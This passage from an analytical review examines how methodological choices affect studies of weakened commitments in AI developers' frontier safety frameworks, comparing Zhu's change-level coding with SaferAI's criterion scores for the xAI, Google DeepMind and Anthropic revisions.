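How the texts are divided into commitments can matter more than how the commitments are matched. To test this, Zhu grouped the 392 changes into 170 framework sections and kept the matches the same. Under the strict standard, developers failed on 64% of individual changes. They failed on 49% of sections if one fully identified change was enough for a section to count as identified, and on 58% if a section failed only when the account missed more than half its changes.

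The problem also arises within a single row, as with Anthropic's compute trigger. In version 2.2, Anthropic required a full assessment if a model met either the compute condition or the six-month condition, so each could have its own row.

Version 3.0 has no counterpart for the compute condition. The six-month condition has a fairly good one, since Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports at least that often. Analysts could call the six-month row retained, strengthened or weakened, depending on how they weigh the change from assessing a model to reporting on risk. Zhu's single weakening would become a removal plus one of those three labels. If the label were "strengthened", the share for the revision would fall from 56 of 60 (93%) to 56 of 61 (92%).

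Splitting one row barely changes the totals, but a coder who split every trigger and list the same way could get quite different totals, particularly if provisions with many parts tend to lose only some of them.

### What the repeat runs could not test

Because the repeat runs all started from the same list of commitments, their close agreement on outcomes can't show whether another coder would have divided the frameworks the same way. The runs also used the same model as the first pass, so if the model missed the same counterpart every time, Zhu had no reason to re-examine that row.

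Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 rows. Each model's outcomes agreed closely with Zhu's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92), but the models coded 78% and 77% of the changes to existing commitments in the sample as losses, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes. Changing the coder moved the result by seven or eight points on this small sample, about as much as the five stronger successors did in Anthropic's revision.

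The lack of an independent human coder is a more serious limit, because Zhu wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Zhu acknowledges that these checks can't establish independence from that hypothesis. The re-examination lowered the share of losses from 77% to 75% and the strict disclosure rate from 67% to 64%, which is some evidence against a bias towards dramatic results. But a much better test would be for someone to match the frameworks from the original texts without seeing Zhu's list. Zhu has released the 50-row sample and its instructions so that others can code it. No developer or researcher seems to have published a reply by early December 2026.

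### Comparing versions by criterion

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares versions by their scores instead. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, such as whether outsiders test the company's safeguards. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project, the researchers listed the changes that lowered a score.

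Fixed criteria replace the questions that an analyst would otherwise have to write for each old provision. The researchers apply the same criteria to both versions, so a developer can split, merge or move its provisions without causing a missed match. But the scores miss any change outside the 65 criteria, and one change can affect several scores. For example, xAI lost marks on three criteria when it weakened its promise of outside testing.

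The lists are also much shorter than Zhu's. They have two entries for xAI's revision of August 2025 and five for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, while Zhu found 34 and 32 material changes in the same revisions. The lists are shorter partly because they cover only weakenings, whereas about half of Zhu's changes in these revisions are strengthenings or additions, and partly because they combine related changes. For example, a single entry covers Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and AI research, although the company edited each one differently. In cybersecurity, it merged two thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one shared definition.

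The two studies broadly agree that both revisions loosened commitments, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Zhu calibrated the coding partly on examples from SaferAI's lists.

The two analyses disagree about one match. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares this promise with a sentence in the August version, which says xAI "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It concludes that no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remains. Zhu treats that sentence as a separate promise about disclosure, traces the testing promise to a different sentence, and codes it as weakened because who has to act has changed.

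Both readings can be right, depending on the question. xAI no longer promises that outsiders will test its safeguards, but it still promises that someone less independent will. The row counts as a loss in Zhu's total under either reading, but the two readings would give opposite answers to a reader who wants to know whether xAI still promises to test its safeguards.
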